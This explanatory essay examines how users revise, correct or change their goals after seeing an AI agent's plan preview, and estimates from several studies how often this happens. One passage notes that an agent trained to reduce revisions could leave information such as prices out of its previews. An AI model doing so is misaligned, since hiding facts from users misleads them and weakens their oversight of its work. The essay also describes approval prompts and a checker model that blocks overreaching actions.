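# Changes of intent when users see an AI agent's plan

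## What does an agent's preview show, and what is it for?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching the web, editing files, filling in forms or booking travel. Some steps cost money or are hard to undo, so many agents show the user a preview before they commit to an action. A preview is anything the agent shows at that point, such as a list of steps, a draft, a partial result or a set of options. The user reads it and replies, but doesn't always approve.

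A user's intent is the goal they want the task to achieve and the conditions on it. The request may express that intent badly, and a preview gives the user a chance to notice. A preview also shows prices, dates and alternatives that the user may not have thought about yet, which can change the intent itself.

A manager might send an agent the request "Plan a two-day offsite for the Lisbon team, 12 people, 9,000 euros". The agent looks things up and, before booking anything, shows the manager a preview of its plan, which flies everyone to Lisbon. Flights take 4,800 euros, which is 400 per person and more than half the budget. The manager replies, "No, one day, somewhere near the office". The agent then has to revise the plan or ask a question, and this exchange may repeat. Execution starts, and money is spent, only after the manager approves the plan.

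The seven-word reply is hard to act on. It specifies the length and the rough location, but not whether the 9,000 euro figure still applies, and it gives no reason. The agent may have misread the request, the manager may have left something out of it, or the manager may want something different after seeing the price of the flights.

### Forms of preview

The most common form of preview is a list of steps. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's guide *Choose a permission mode* (as of September 2026), the program normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let the agent run, approve it and review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and type what should change. The user can also edit the plan directly in a text editor. A sample plan from Anthropic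 lists the files that will change, the order of work, a risk (another system accepts only 50 requests a second) and the tests that will show whether the work is done.

Research agents work in much the same way. Google's Deep Research agent searches for several minutes and writes a report with citations. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes a setting called collaborative planning, which makes the agent respond with a research plan instead of a report. The user can refine the plan over several turns before approving it. ChatGPT users can edit the proposed plan before the research begins and interrupt later to change the focus or the sources, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. In creative software, Adobe's agent now shows its plan first, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *Adobe Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model*.

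An agent can also offer several options and let the user pick. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers using its agent toolkit, describes a tool that lets an agent ask the user multiple-choice questions when a task has more than one valid approach. Developers can have the agent attach a visual mockup to each choice. The manager might see Lisbon, a country hotel and a venue down the road side by side. The agent writes both the questions and the options, so it also determines which options are left out.

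A draft is a version of the product itself. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for everyday chores, composes emails and edits documents. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* tells users to expect Spark to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, makes a purchase or changes a shared document. For the offsite, a draft might be the invitation to the twelve guests, ready to send. Spark also shows partial results. It can fill a shopping basket before anything is paid for, and a side panel marks which steps are complete, current or still to come.

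Some systems show steps while they are still planning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* announced such a feature for an earlier ChatGPT model, which could set out a plan at the start of its answer so that the user could redirect it midway. *Interactive Speculative Planning* (Hua, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller design with two agents, one fast and fairly weak, the other slow and stronger. The fast agent guesses the next step. While the slow agent computes that same step, it also starts on the following one, assuming the guess is right. If the guess matches the slow agent's result, this saves time. If it doesn't, the slow agent's step replaces it and the system discards everything built on the wrong guess. The interface shows the steps in order, and when one takes too long or looks wrong, the user can interrupt and type a different step, which the system then treats as correct.

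Hua and colleagues wanted to cut waiting time. Even without interruptions, total planning time fell by 20 to 42 percent on a set of image and language tasks and by 19 to 25 percent on a set of travel-planning tasks, though this generally took more computation. They tested interruptions only with simulated users who lose patience after a set number of seconds, so the results don't show whether watching a plan take shape changes what people want.

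The design also lets the user correct only the current step, with no way to go back to one the interface has fully shown. Suppose the plan for the offsite fixes the trip at two days in its first step and finds the price of flights in its fourth. A manager who sees the price and then wants a one-day trip cannot change the first step. Hua and colleagues list the ability to revisit earlier steps as future work. Because the fast agent's guesses run before the slow agent has checked them, the display of those steps comes too late to be a preview, and Hua and colleagues restrict the present system to low-stakes tasks.

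### Checking and deciding

These forms serve two purposes that product guides tend not to distinguish. One is to let users check that the agent understood them. For Spark's browsing tasks, Google tells users to review the plan and see whether the agent has correctly understood the prompt, the web page and their personal information. On this view, the user already has an intent when making the request and the preview shows whether the agent understood it, so an agent that never misunderstood anyone would not need a preview for this purpose.

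The other purpose is to help users decide what they want. In Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, the advice on the opening prompt is "Don't overthink it", because the user will see the plan and can change it before the work starts. In a sample exchange from Google's developer guide, the user asks for research on TPUs, Google's AI chips, receives a plan, and then asks for more on how the chips differ from competitors' hardware and less on their history. This reply doesn't correct an error, since the request mentioned neither history nor competitors and a plan with plenty of history would have been a fair reading of it.

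JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, the guide to planning in a coding agent called Junie, invites users to check the plan and push back on the agent's assumptions. It also treats the plan as a "living design document" for sessions in which the requirements change. Anthropic recommends review at the planning stage because changing course then only means editing a document. That reason applies whether the agent got something wrong or the user had second thoughts.

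How to judge whether a preview worked depends on its purpose. If it is for checking, a quick yes is the best outcome, and every revision points to a failure by the agent or the user. If it is for deciding, a revision may mean the preview worked, and a quick yes may only mean that nobody read it. A company that counts revisions as errors would mark the manager's reply as a failure without knowing whether it was one.

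Claude Code's default setting separates checking an agent's actions from helping users work out what they want. Anthropic starts sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions in auto mode, where the agent proceeds without routine permission prompts and users have to ask if they want a plan first. A second model does much of the checking, and the actions it blocks include those that go beyond the request. It compares actions with the request as written, so it can't tell whether the user would have wanted something else after seeing the plan. Auto mode also nudges the agent to continue without stopping for clarifying questions. This may suit people who know what they want and are tired of clicking "approve", but other users lose a chance to find out what they want.

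When a preview does appear, the controls under it seldom record why the user objected. A user might choose "No, keep planning" because the agent misunderstood the request or because they changed their mind. Anthropic's toolkit guide lists six replies to a proposed action: approve it, approve it with changes, approve it and stop asking about such actions, reject it, suggest an alternative, or redirect the agent entirely. The list classifies replies by what happens to the pending action. Redirecting the agent sounds most like setting a new goal, but a user would also choose it if the agent had badly misread the request. The agent can learn even less from approval with changes because, according to Anthropic, it sees the result of the altered action but isn't told that anyone altered it.

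### The fixed goal in alignment theory

Alignment theory is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, and one of its main models describes an agent that does not know its user's goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as a game between a human and a robot. Games of this kind are known as assistance games. At every step both players receive the same reward:

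R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ is what the human does, aᴿ is what the robot does, and θ (theta) is the human's goal, which determines how much each outcome is worth. θ is drawn at random at the start and then stays the same, while s changes with every move. Only the human sees θ, but both know which values were likely. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the same arrangement, in which both players pursue an objective that only the human knows and the robot must infer it from what the human does.

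The model explains a good deal about helpful behaviour. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human can make two items of office supplies, and afterwards the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. But a robot with no other evidence would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, for a reward of 1.00, a robot that reads this as near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 from the robot's work. The human therefore has reason to act informatively, and the robot has reason to pay attention, without a separate instruction to either.

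The offsite fits this scheme up to a point. θ would represent how much the manager values a second day, a trip abroad and each euro saved. The request is a move by the human, the preview a move by the robot, and the reply another move by the human. After the reply, the robot looks for the θ that best accounts for both of the manager's messages. This process is checking in mathematical form, and it suits the problem the theory began with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and remark that people are prone to misstate their objectives, which implies that they have objectives to misstate.

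The game cannot represent a preview that changes the user's goal. The robot's moves can change the world and reveal information about θ, but they cannot change θ. Nor can the game represent a preview that helps the user decide what they want, because the human knows θ from the start. If the manager sincerely wanted two days until the plan appeared and now sincerely wants one, a robot built on this model has to treat both messages as evidence about a single, constant wish. It has no reason to prefer the later message just because it is later. It might compromise by proposing a hotel near the office with one overnight stay, which would allow for a second day the manager no longer wants.

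A defender of the model can reply that θ may be as detailed as anyone likes. The reward depends on the state of the world as well as on θ, so perhaps the manager always preferred two days if flights were cheap and one day if they were expensive. In that case, the preview supplied a price and the goal did not change. This describes many replies fairly, and is worth considering before concluding that a goal has changed. But it requires the manager to have ranked short local offsites against long expensive ones before the question came up. Some managers will have done so. For a manager who had never thought about flights, θ would have to contain an answer that nobody, including the manager, had worked out yet.

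## What is the difference between a changed goal, a misunderstood goal and an unfinished one?

If a manager has never had a view on flights, an agent can't misunderstand that view and the manager can't change it. To tell what happened in an exchange, we have to compare four things: what the user wanted when making the request, how they worded it, what the agent took the words to mean, and what the user wants now. We have to do this separately for each point, because a single reply may deal with length, place and cost, and the user may have changed their mind about one, been misunderstood on another and never considered the third.

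Every row in the table below is about the length of an offsite. In all but the last, the preview shows two days and the manager replies that it should be one.

| Case | Wanted at the time | Wording of the request | Agent's reading | Wanted now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | one day | "one day" | two days | one day |
| Slip | one day | "two days" | two days | one day |
| Omission | one day | nothing about length | two days | one day |
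| Unformed intent | no view | nothing about length | two days | one day |
| Changed intent | two days | "two days" | two days | one day |
| Means only | one day | "one day" | one day | one day |

Miscommunication covers three cases in which the user's wish stayed the same but failed to reach the agent. In a misreading, the agent misunderstood a correct request. In a slip, the user wrote something other than what they wanted. In an omission, the user left a wish out of the request, so the agent guessed. An intent is unformed if the user had no wish on the point before seeing it in the preview, and changed if the user had a definite wish and now has a different one.

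The reply "No, one day" fits any of the first five rows, because in each the agent planned two days and the manager now wants one. The rows differ only in what the manager wanted when making the request and how they worded it, and the agent can look up only the wording.

Two of these cases can also occur together. Suppose the manager wanted and asked for two days, the agent planned three, and the manager now wants one. The agent misread the request, and the manager changed their mind. So even when the agent has clearly made a mistake, the user's goal may also have changed.

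In the last row, all four entries agree, but the manager still objects to how the plan reaches the goal. The plan might book the venue through a travel agency when the manager would rather phone the venue directly. One way to check is to ask whether the manager would be content if the agency had already made the booking. If so, the goal stands and the manager objects only to a step. If the manager refuses to deal with that agency at all, avoiding it is a condition on the task, and the right row depends on whether the manager held that condition before seeing the plan.

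### The offsite reply

The request was for "a two-day offsite for the Lisbon team", and the reply was "No, one day, somewhere near the office".

The request specified two days and the agent planned two days, which rules out a misreading or an omission about length. Unformed intent is unlikely, although people sometimes write "two-day" out of habit without thinking about it. That leaves a slip or a changed intent. A slip would need some explanation, such as the manager copying last year's request and forgetting to edit it. If the manager wanted two days when sending the request, the goal has changed.

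The phrase "the Lisbon team" can mean a team that works in Lisbon or one that is going there, and the agent planned for a team that was going there. If the twelve people already work in Lisbon, the manager never wanted flights, "near the office" refers to somewhere in Lisbon, and the half of the reply about place corrects a misreading. One could instead blame the wording, which allows the agent's interpretation. Misreading is the better name if the agent could have checked where the team works, for instance in a staff directory. If it couldn't, the case lies somewhere between a misreading and an omission. The manager's wish stayed the same either way.

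On these assumptions, the seven words contain both a correction and a change of goal. An agent that treats the whole reply as a correction will wrongly conclude that the manager never wanted two days. One that treats it all as a change of goal will wrongly conclude that the manager was willing to fly twelve people to the city they already live in until the price came up.

If the team instead works in Berlin and the manager really did want to take them to Lisbon, the same seven words express two changes of goal and no correction. The right reading depends on where the twelve people work, and that information is in neither message.

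The 9,000 euros may have been a limit or an amount to spend, and the manager may never have considered what a day near the office should cost. If the manager never considered it, the agent can't find an answer by studying the request more closely.

### Reveal, revision and switch

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, give a notation for some of these cases. They write a user's intent at turn t of a conversation as

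Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ)

Here fₜ is the function, meaning the task the user wants done, such as finding a restaurant. Cₜ is the set of arguments, the details of the task, such as the city and the cuisine. Cₜʳᵉᵛ is the part of Cₜ that the user has already revealed to the agent, and yₜ is the correct answer. The intent can then move from one turn to the next in three ways:

- **Reveal:** fₜ = fₜ₋₁ and Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁, while Cʳᵉᵛ may grow. A user who asked for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan. The intent is the same as before and the agent knows more of it.
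- **Revision:** fₜ = fₜ₋₁ and the number of revealed arguments is the same, but at least one has a new value. The user now wants Brooklyn instead of New York.
- **Switch:** fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁. The user moves from finding a restaurant to booking a table, and details common to both tasks carry over.

In a reveal, the user supplies something they had left out. In a revision they change a condition of the task, and in a switch they change the task itself, so both are changed intents. If the manager did want a two-day offsite at first, cutting it to one day is a revision. Dropping the offsite and asking for a plan to refurbish the office would be a switch.

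The notation can't represent the other cases. Iₜ describes only the user, so it can't record a misreading by the agent. Cʳᵉᵛ is by definition part of C, so anything the user has revealed must be something the user wants, which excludes slips. The notation also can't represent an unformed intent, because a reveal requires the detail to have been in C all along, and a revision replaces a value the user had already given.

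The simulated users in the experiments don't clearly separate slips from changes of mind. Tack and colleagues build each conversation backwards from a test problem with a known answer. The problem becomes the user's final position, and they generate a different earlier value for the user to replace. The users revise with stock phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and in one example the user explains that they had two numbers swapped. By the four-part test this is a slip, although the equations represent it as a new intent. The difference hardly matters to the score, which measures whether the final answer fits the latest values, so a good score would not show that a model can distinguish a change of mind from a corrected typing error. Most models did worse at this than when they received the whole task at once.

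### Revising beliefs and updating them

Logicians faced a similar problem with databases. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished two ways to change a store of knowledge. Revision is for new information about a world that has stayed the same. Update is for a world that has changed, as when someone tells a payroll database to "increase Joe's salary by 5%". The old salary was correct until the raise. Confusingly, Tack and colleagues use "revision" for a change in the user's wishes, which a logician would handle as an update.

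The same sentence can lead to different conclusions depending on whether you revise or update your beliefs. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a basket that contains either an apple or a banana. If you learn that there was never a banana in it, you revise and conclude that it contains an apple. If you learn that somebody has just taken out any banana that was there, you update and conclude that it contains an apple or nothing.

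Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, sets out the general rules:

Revision: [K ∗ φ] = min([φ], ≤ₖ)

Update: [K ◇ φ] = the union, over every w in [K], of min([φ], ≤w)

K is what the agent believes, and [K] is the set of situations it considers possible. The new information is φ, and [φ] is the set of situations in which φ is true. Revision uses a single ranking, ≤ₖ, of how plausible situations are given everything the agent believes, and selects the most plausible ones in which φ is true. In the basket example, "apple" was already possible and "empty" was not, so only "apple" remains. Update takes each possible situation w separately, ranks situations by how close they are to w (≤w), and replaces w with the closest one in which φ is true. It keeps all the results. "Apple" stays, "banana" becomes "empty", and the agent now considers both "apple" and "empty" possible.

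For an agent, the "world" in this scheme is the user's wishes. Suppose its notes show that the manager wants either a boat trip or a dinner on the evening of the offsite, but not which. The manager then writes "no boat trip". If this is a correction, and the manager never wanted a boat trip, the agent can conclude that they want dinner. If the manager did want one but has changed their mind, they may want dinner or they may want to go home. An agent that treats a change of mind as a correction may therefore book a dinner the manager doesn't want.

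In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues describe an agent that can tell an update from a revision by looking back at its old belief. The agent holds that the belief was correct at the time if it was updated, but mistaken if it was revised.

Dating each entry makes the distinction easier to keep. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, argue that revision can work in a changing world as long as the truth of the statements themselves doesn't change over time. For example, if the manager wanted two days on Monday, "on Monday the manager wanted two days" is still true after they change their mind on Tuesday. The agent therefore keeps the Monday entry and adds a new one. If the manager made a slip on Monday, the agent deletes the Monday entry.

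Some cases need both operations. In another example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, an agent goes to bed believing that the lawn is dry and finds it wet in the morning. It revises its belief about the lawn, infers that it rained, and updates its other beliefs to match, so it now expects the road to be wet too. An agent could treat the offsite reply the same way. If it infers that the price of the flights changed the manager's mind, it should also doubt the expensive restaurant, which the manager didn't mention.

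Sakama and Inoue (2003), in *An Abductive Framework for Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, argue that new evidence alone can't in general settle whether the world has changed or an earlier belief was wrong. In their example, a database records that a bird called Tweety has a broken wing, and then someone sees Tweety fly. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken. Their own method doesn't strictly separate updating the database from correcting it. The manager's "one day" is similar evidence, since it shows what the manager wants now but not what the manager wanted before. Tweety's wing either was or wasn't broken, even if nobody can find out, but it is less clear that every question about what a user wanted has an answer.

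### Hard cases

In the version where the team works in Berlin, suppose the manager gives up on Lisbon because of the fares. This is a changed intent, because two days in Lisbon was a definite goal and the manager no longer wants the agent to pursue it, even if they would still love to go. If the manager had a limit of 3,000 euros for travel and hadn't mentioned it, this would be an omission instead. And if the trip could not have been done for less than 9,000 euros, the request contained two conditions that could not both be met, and the manager had to give one up however carefully the agent read the request.

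Fares might halve the following week. Sakama and Inoue describe a similar case, in which a man reserves a concert seat, cancels it because of a meeting with a client, and then hears that the client is ill. The meeting is off, but his reservation isn't automatically restored. They contrast this with a television that is on by default whenever there is power, so it comes back on after a power cut. A dropped goal may resemble either the reservation or the television. Some managers want Lisbon whenever they can afford it, while others have already told the team about the place down the road. An agent that notices the cheaper fares can mention them, but it has no grounds to restore the trip.

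A user may also misremember the request. The manager writes "I said one day", but the record contains "two-day". The record shows that the agent read the request correctly, but the manager may have meant one day and written two by mistake, or they may have wanted two, changed their mind and forgotten. The manager's memory is the most direct evidence of what they wanted, and it is already wrong about the wording. In either case, the agent should now plan one day, because that is what the manager wants. However, anyone who logs the complaint as given will record an agent error that never happened.

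The hardest case to classify is one where the user had no earlier view on the point. Suppose the agent now looks "near the office" and proposes a vineyard forty minutes away by train, and the manager replies, "Closer than that". If the manager had no distance in mind before seeing the proposal, it is hard to say whether the agent misread "near" or the manager changed what they wanted.

Wittgenstein gave the example of a person in a city square who tells someone to "stand roughly there", a passage reproduced in Shawver's commentary, *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. The instruction works even though the speaker draws no boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in Fuller's *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), made a similar point about rules. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly bans cars, but someone has to decide whether it also bans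 roller skates and toy cars. In the same way, a hotel 300 kilometres away would plainly be a misreading of "near the office", and a café next door plainly would not, but the manager may never have decided whether somewhere like the vineyard counts. If so, the question of whether the manager changed the goal or the agent misread it has no answer, because the manager had no earlier wish on that point.

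Legal scholars still disagree about whether gaps are in the language of the law or in the law itself. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) describes a long confusion over which of the two Hart meant. For an agent, the corresponding difference is between an omission, where the user left something out of the request, and an unformed intent, where the user hasn't decided what they want. Asking users what they meant can fill in an omission, but if their intent is unformed, the question makes them decide something.

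The manager arguably did have a wish about distance, since they would have answered if someone had asked. The same is true of many omissions. A rough test is whether the answer would have depended on how the agent asked. If the manager would have said "twenty minutes at most" however the agent put the question, they already had a limit and left it out. If they would have said twenty minutes when shown a photograph of a car park but an hour when shown one of a vineyard, they had no limit to report. Psychologists have evidence that many preferences depend on the question in this way. The test is counterfactual, so nobody can run it in a live session, and some cases will remain unclear.

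### What depends on the diagnosis

The diagnosis affects which finished work the agent should keep. Suppose it has collected fares, a shortlist of hotels, a list of meeting venues in Lisbon, the dietary needs of twelve people and a programme for two days. The dietary list is useful under any diagnosis, but the fares and hotels are not. Whether the venues are useful depends on the diagnosis. They may be what the manager is asking for if the team works in Lisbon, but they are useless if it works in Berlin. After a misreading, the agent should also check everything else it built on the same wrong assumption, such as a noon start chosen to leave time for the flight. If the manager had disputed only the means, the agent could replace one step and keep the rest.

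Memory is a second reason to distinguish the three. To finish the current task, an agent mostly needs to know which requirements apply now. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent drift" for the failure in which superseded parts of an intent continue to influence the answer or action, and proposes that the agent keep an explicit record of active requirements. That record has to exclude ideas the user raised and then rejected. A manager who writes "Could we do one day? No, leave it at two" has the same intent as before, but *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that merely mentioning a rejected change can mislead a model. If the manager had switched to one day, the agent could keep the record accurate without knowing whether "two" had been a slip or a former wish.

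The agent does need to tell these cases apart if it will work for the manager again, because they affect what it should remember. After a misreading, it should remember the correct fact, that the Lisbon team works in Lisbon. An omission may reveal a standing preference that the agent should apply next time without being told. A slip reveals nothing about the manager's tastes. A changed intent is the easiest to store wrongly. "For this offsite, wanted two days, then one" is accurate, but "Prefers one-day offsites" generalises from one case, and next year the manager may get a short offsite they never asked for. If the manager formed the preference while looking at a particular set of options, the agent should store those options too, since a different set might have led to a different preference.

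The diagnosis determines whether the first plan was an error, which matters to anyone who trains or tests agents. The plan was an error if the agent misread the request. If the user made a slip or changed their mind, the agent produced a good plan for the request it received. In the case of a changed mind, the agent's belief about what the user wanted was also correct until the change, by the standard of Shapiro and colleagues. If the user left something out or had not yet formed an intent, the answer is less clear, because it depends on whether the agent's guess was reasonable and whether it should have asked. Tack and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the last turn.

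A developer who trains on real sessions can't avoid this problem so easily. Counting every revision as an error penalises the agent when users change their minds as well as when it misreads them. The agent can then reduce revisions by reading requests more carefully, but also by leaving information that might change a user's mind, such as the price of the flights, out of the preview.

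## How often do users change their goals while an agent is working?

No study appears to have directly counted how many revisions are changes of goal, which developers need to know if they want to stop counting every revision as an error. The nearest figures come from research on other questions, such as why people interrupt coding agents. They range from under half a percent of turns (one user message plus everything the agent does in response) to 8 percent of sessions (whole conversations). Changed goals seem to be a small minority of what users say back to agents, but the estimates depend heavily on who did the counting and how.

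### Interruptions

The largest sample comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 500,000 cases in which a user interrupted Claude Code mid-task. A Claude model read each interruption with the surrounding session and gave a reason for it, and similar reasons were then grouped.

Users changed the requirements mid-task in only 5 percent of cases. In 32 percent, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. By these labels, that was about six times as common as changing the requirements. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In another 7 percent, users had enough help to carry on alone, and in 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves. The published reasons cover only 68 percent of cases, so the rest may include more changes to the requirements.

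New users, with around ten sessions behind them, interrupted in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Multiplying the two figures for experienced users gives a rough rate:

0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045

That is a little under half a percent, or one turn in about 220. For new users it would be one turn in 400.

The 5 percent figure is a weak estimate. It combines all users, and experienced users may interrupt for different reasons from beginners. A bigger problem is that users who change their minds don't usually interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most people can wait for the agent to finish and then type the new request, which doesn't count as an interruption.

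Replies to the agent's own questions don't count either. Anthropic also looked at 500,000 completed turns to see why Claude Code stops by itself. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A choice of approaches is a preview, but a user who reads the options and decides on something else altogether is counted as answering a question. The data don't include users' replies.

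The interruption rate also depends on Claude Code's settings. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, and people who approve every step have little need to interrupt. Sessions on several subscriptions now start in auto mode, so the rates from early 2026 may no longer hold.

### Mind changers and nitpickers

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) looked at whole sessions instead. The September 2026 version of their dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects whose developers chose to log their work with coding agents. A language model read a timeline of each session and sorted the user into one of four types. An "expert nitpicker" makes precise corrections but keeps the same goal throughout. A "vague requester" gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. A "mind changer" shifts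 the goal or the requirements partway through. Sessions that fit none of these are labeled "other".

Mind changers accounted for 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code the developer kept, and 8.0 percent of other sessions. The first group made up 41 percent of all sessions, so the overall share of mind changers should be between 6 and 7 percent. Expert nitpickers were the most common type.

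Nitpickers and mind changers both send a lot of objections, so a long run of objections is not in itself a sign that the user's goal has changed. A manager who keeps the two days in Lisbon but wants a later flight, a quieter hotel and a different restaurant is a nitpicker, while one who drops Lisbon for a day near the office is a mind changer. In Baumann and colleagues' example, a developer first wanted to hide a command in a program and then wanted to remove it entirely.

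However, the two types don't correspond exactly to stable and changed intent. If the manager asked for morning flights and now wants evening ones, the intent has changed, but the classifier might well label this as fine-tuning.

The classifier's instructions could also make the count too low or too high. The model is supposed to pick the dominant pattern and not make too much of an isolated incident, so the count can leave out one change of mind in a long session of precise corrections. But the model is also supposed to choose "mind changer" if the session has more than one distinct goal and the goal changed, unless the goals are parts of a single objective. A user who finishes one job, is happy with it and starts another could get the label without having changed their mind.

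The labelling is also not very accurate. Two human annotators, working separately, agreed on the type in 71 of 90 sessions, and the model matched the final human label in 69 of 100. If mind changers were as rare in that sample as in the full dataset, it contained about seven, too few to tell how well the model finds them. Baumann and colleagues themselves warn against taking such labels at face value.

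The groups with rates of 4.6 and 8.0 percent differ by whose code ended up in the project, and a change of goal can affect that. A developer who changes course, throws away the agent's code and writes something else by hand will land in the 8.0 percent group. The gap therefore doesn't establish that people who delegate more change their minds less. If a developer abandons the agent's work altogether, the log may never reach the dataset, so some of the most complete changes of goal are probably missing.

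### Corrections that may be changes

In the Claude Code sessions of SWE-chat, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected after 45.7 percent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. If even one in ten of those objections were a change of mind, users would change their minds in about 4.6 percent of turns, ten times the estimate from interruptions.

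The labels can't show whether one in ten is realistic. The model's instructions define a "correction" as a message that supplies missing context, clears up a misunderstanding, points out a factual error or changes the requirements, direction or scope. The examples include both "you changed the wrong file", which points out a misreading, and "on second thought, skip the tests", which is a change of intent, so even a perfect classifier following these instructions would give both the same label.

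Some changes of intent would also not count as pushback. The instructions list "change the button color to blue" as an ordinary next step, but if the user had earlier asked for a green button, this polite request would be a change of intent.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies' data overlap. They remark at the outset that developers often change direction as they see what the agent produces, but their classification scheme has no category for this. They looked for breakdowns between developer and agent that showed up when the developer objected, and a language model assigned at least one cause to each of the 16,118 episodes they kept. All the causes are failings of the agent except an ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent instruction (15 percent)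 and "cannot determine" (27 percent).

Tang and colleagues started with a separate category for inconsistent instructions, which might have caught some changes of mind, but they merged it into another because it covered only 0.11 percent of records. This low figure doesn't show that users rarely change their goals, because the study looked for agents' mistakes, and a developer can change plans without the agent having made one.

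One of their examples shows how hard it is to classify these cases. A developer asked "could we paginate?", the agent built a page that loads more items as you scroll, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues record this as a misread intent caused by an underspecified instruction. The developer may well have wanted page buttons from the start and not said so. But they may also have had no preference until they saw a page without buttons, and the log would look the same.

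### Replies to the plan itself

Studies of interruptions are a poor guide to how users respond when they preview a plan. A user who rejects a plan, comments on it or edits it in a text editor may not be interrupting anything, and the edits may not appear in the conversation. Tang and colleagues exclude silent edits and rejections for this reason.

In the SWE-chat dataset, agents issue a specific command when they finish planning and are ready to start work. That command makes up only 0.1 percent of agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7 percent of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in just as the agent moves from planning to execution.

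The dataset's totals allow a rough guess at how often users interrupt right after a plan. It has 2,966 of these commands and about 229,000 user messages. Applying the 4.5 percent interruption rate gives roughly 1,000 to 1,500 such interruptions, depending on whether we count all agents or only Claude Code's share. That would be between a third and a half of all finished plans. The true figure is lower if many interrupted turns ended before the agent had run any command. It also includes interruptions made for any reason, so it is closer to an upper limit on changes of goal at this point than an estimate of them.

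To find out what people ask for at this stage, somebody has to code the requests. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, did so for 16 developers who each reviewed two plans. They used an ordinary plan mode for one and Waypoint, a tool for commenting on individual parts of a plan, for the other. The developers intervened 99 times, and because some messages bundled several points together, the researchers split these into 137 separate items:

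| What the item did | Number |
|---|---|
| Asked for clarification | 28 |
| Asked for tests or other evidence | 26 |
| Corrected or added required behaviour | 22 |
| Changed how the plan was presented | 19 |
| Constrained how to build the software | 13 |
| Asked for more detail | 11 |
| Steered the agent or the session | 10 |
| Endorsed part of the plan | 8 |

The table has no row for changed goals. They would most likely fall among the 22 items about required behaviour (16 percent of the total), but that row mixes corrections with additions. The set-up also made changes of goal unlikely, because the researchers gave each developer a written ticket that listed the requirements and ruled certain things out, so the goal was not really the developer's to change. Some developers added to it anyway. One ticket asked for a trash folder, and a developer decided while reviewing the plan that items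 should stay in it for 30 days, with a display of the days remaining. This looks more like someone working out an unformed intent than changing their goal.

The interface made a large difference to how often developers intervened. They did so 67 times in Waypoint and 32 times in ordinary plan mode, although they sent the plan back for revision 21 times in each. This is probably because Waypoint made small objections easier to express, rather than because developers had twice as many thoughts about its plans. Any base rate from a single product will therefore partly reflect how much effort it takes to object. Only two of the 67 interventions in Waypoint were direct edits to the plan's text, so a log of edits alone would have missed nearly all of them.

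Approval rates are a simpler measure, but they can miss changes of intent. Felder and colleagues cite an earlier system, HULA, whose users approved 82 percent of the plans it generated successfully. Users could therefore have withheld approval because their goal had changed for at most 18 percent of those plans. But approval doesn't show that the user read the plan. Of ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, set themselves a time limit or approved them with little or no scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Users who miss a step that would have changed their mind may realize this only when the work is done.

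At first sight, *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* has the most direct evidence.

Users in that 2025 study made 24 edits to the messages and plans of a group of agents. Fourteen edits added more specific instructions, five simplified the instructions, and five modified the plan's goal. These users were debugging, and they changed a plan's goal to see what the agents would have done with a different one, so the five goal edits don't show that the users wanted something different.

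### Outside coding

Almost all of this evidence comes from programmers, but Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, studied 24 spreadsheet users. Each did one task with an agent that planned first and one with an agent that edited the spreadsheet straight away. The tasks were to make a personal budget or schedule, or to choose a holiday or a film from a table of data. Unlike the developers, who worked from tickets, these users were working out what they wanted.

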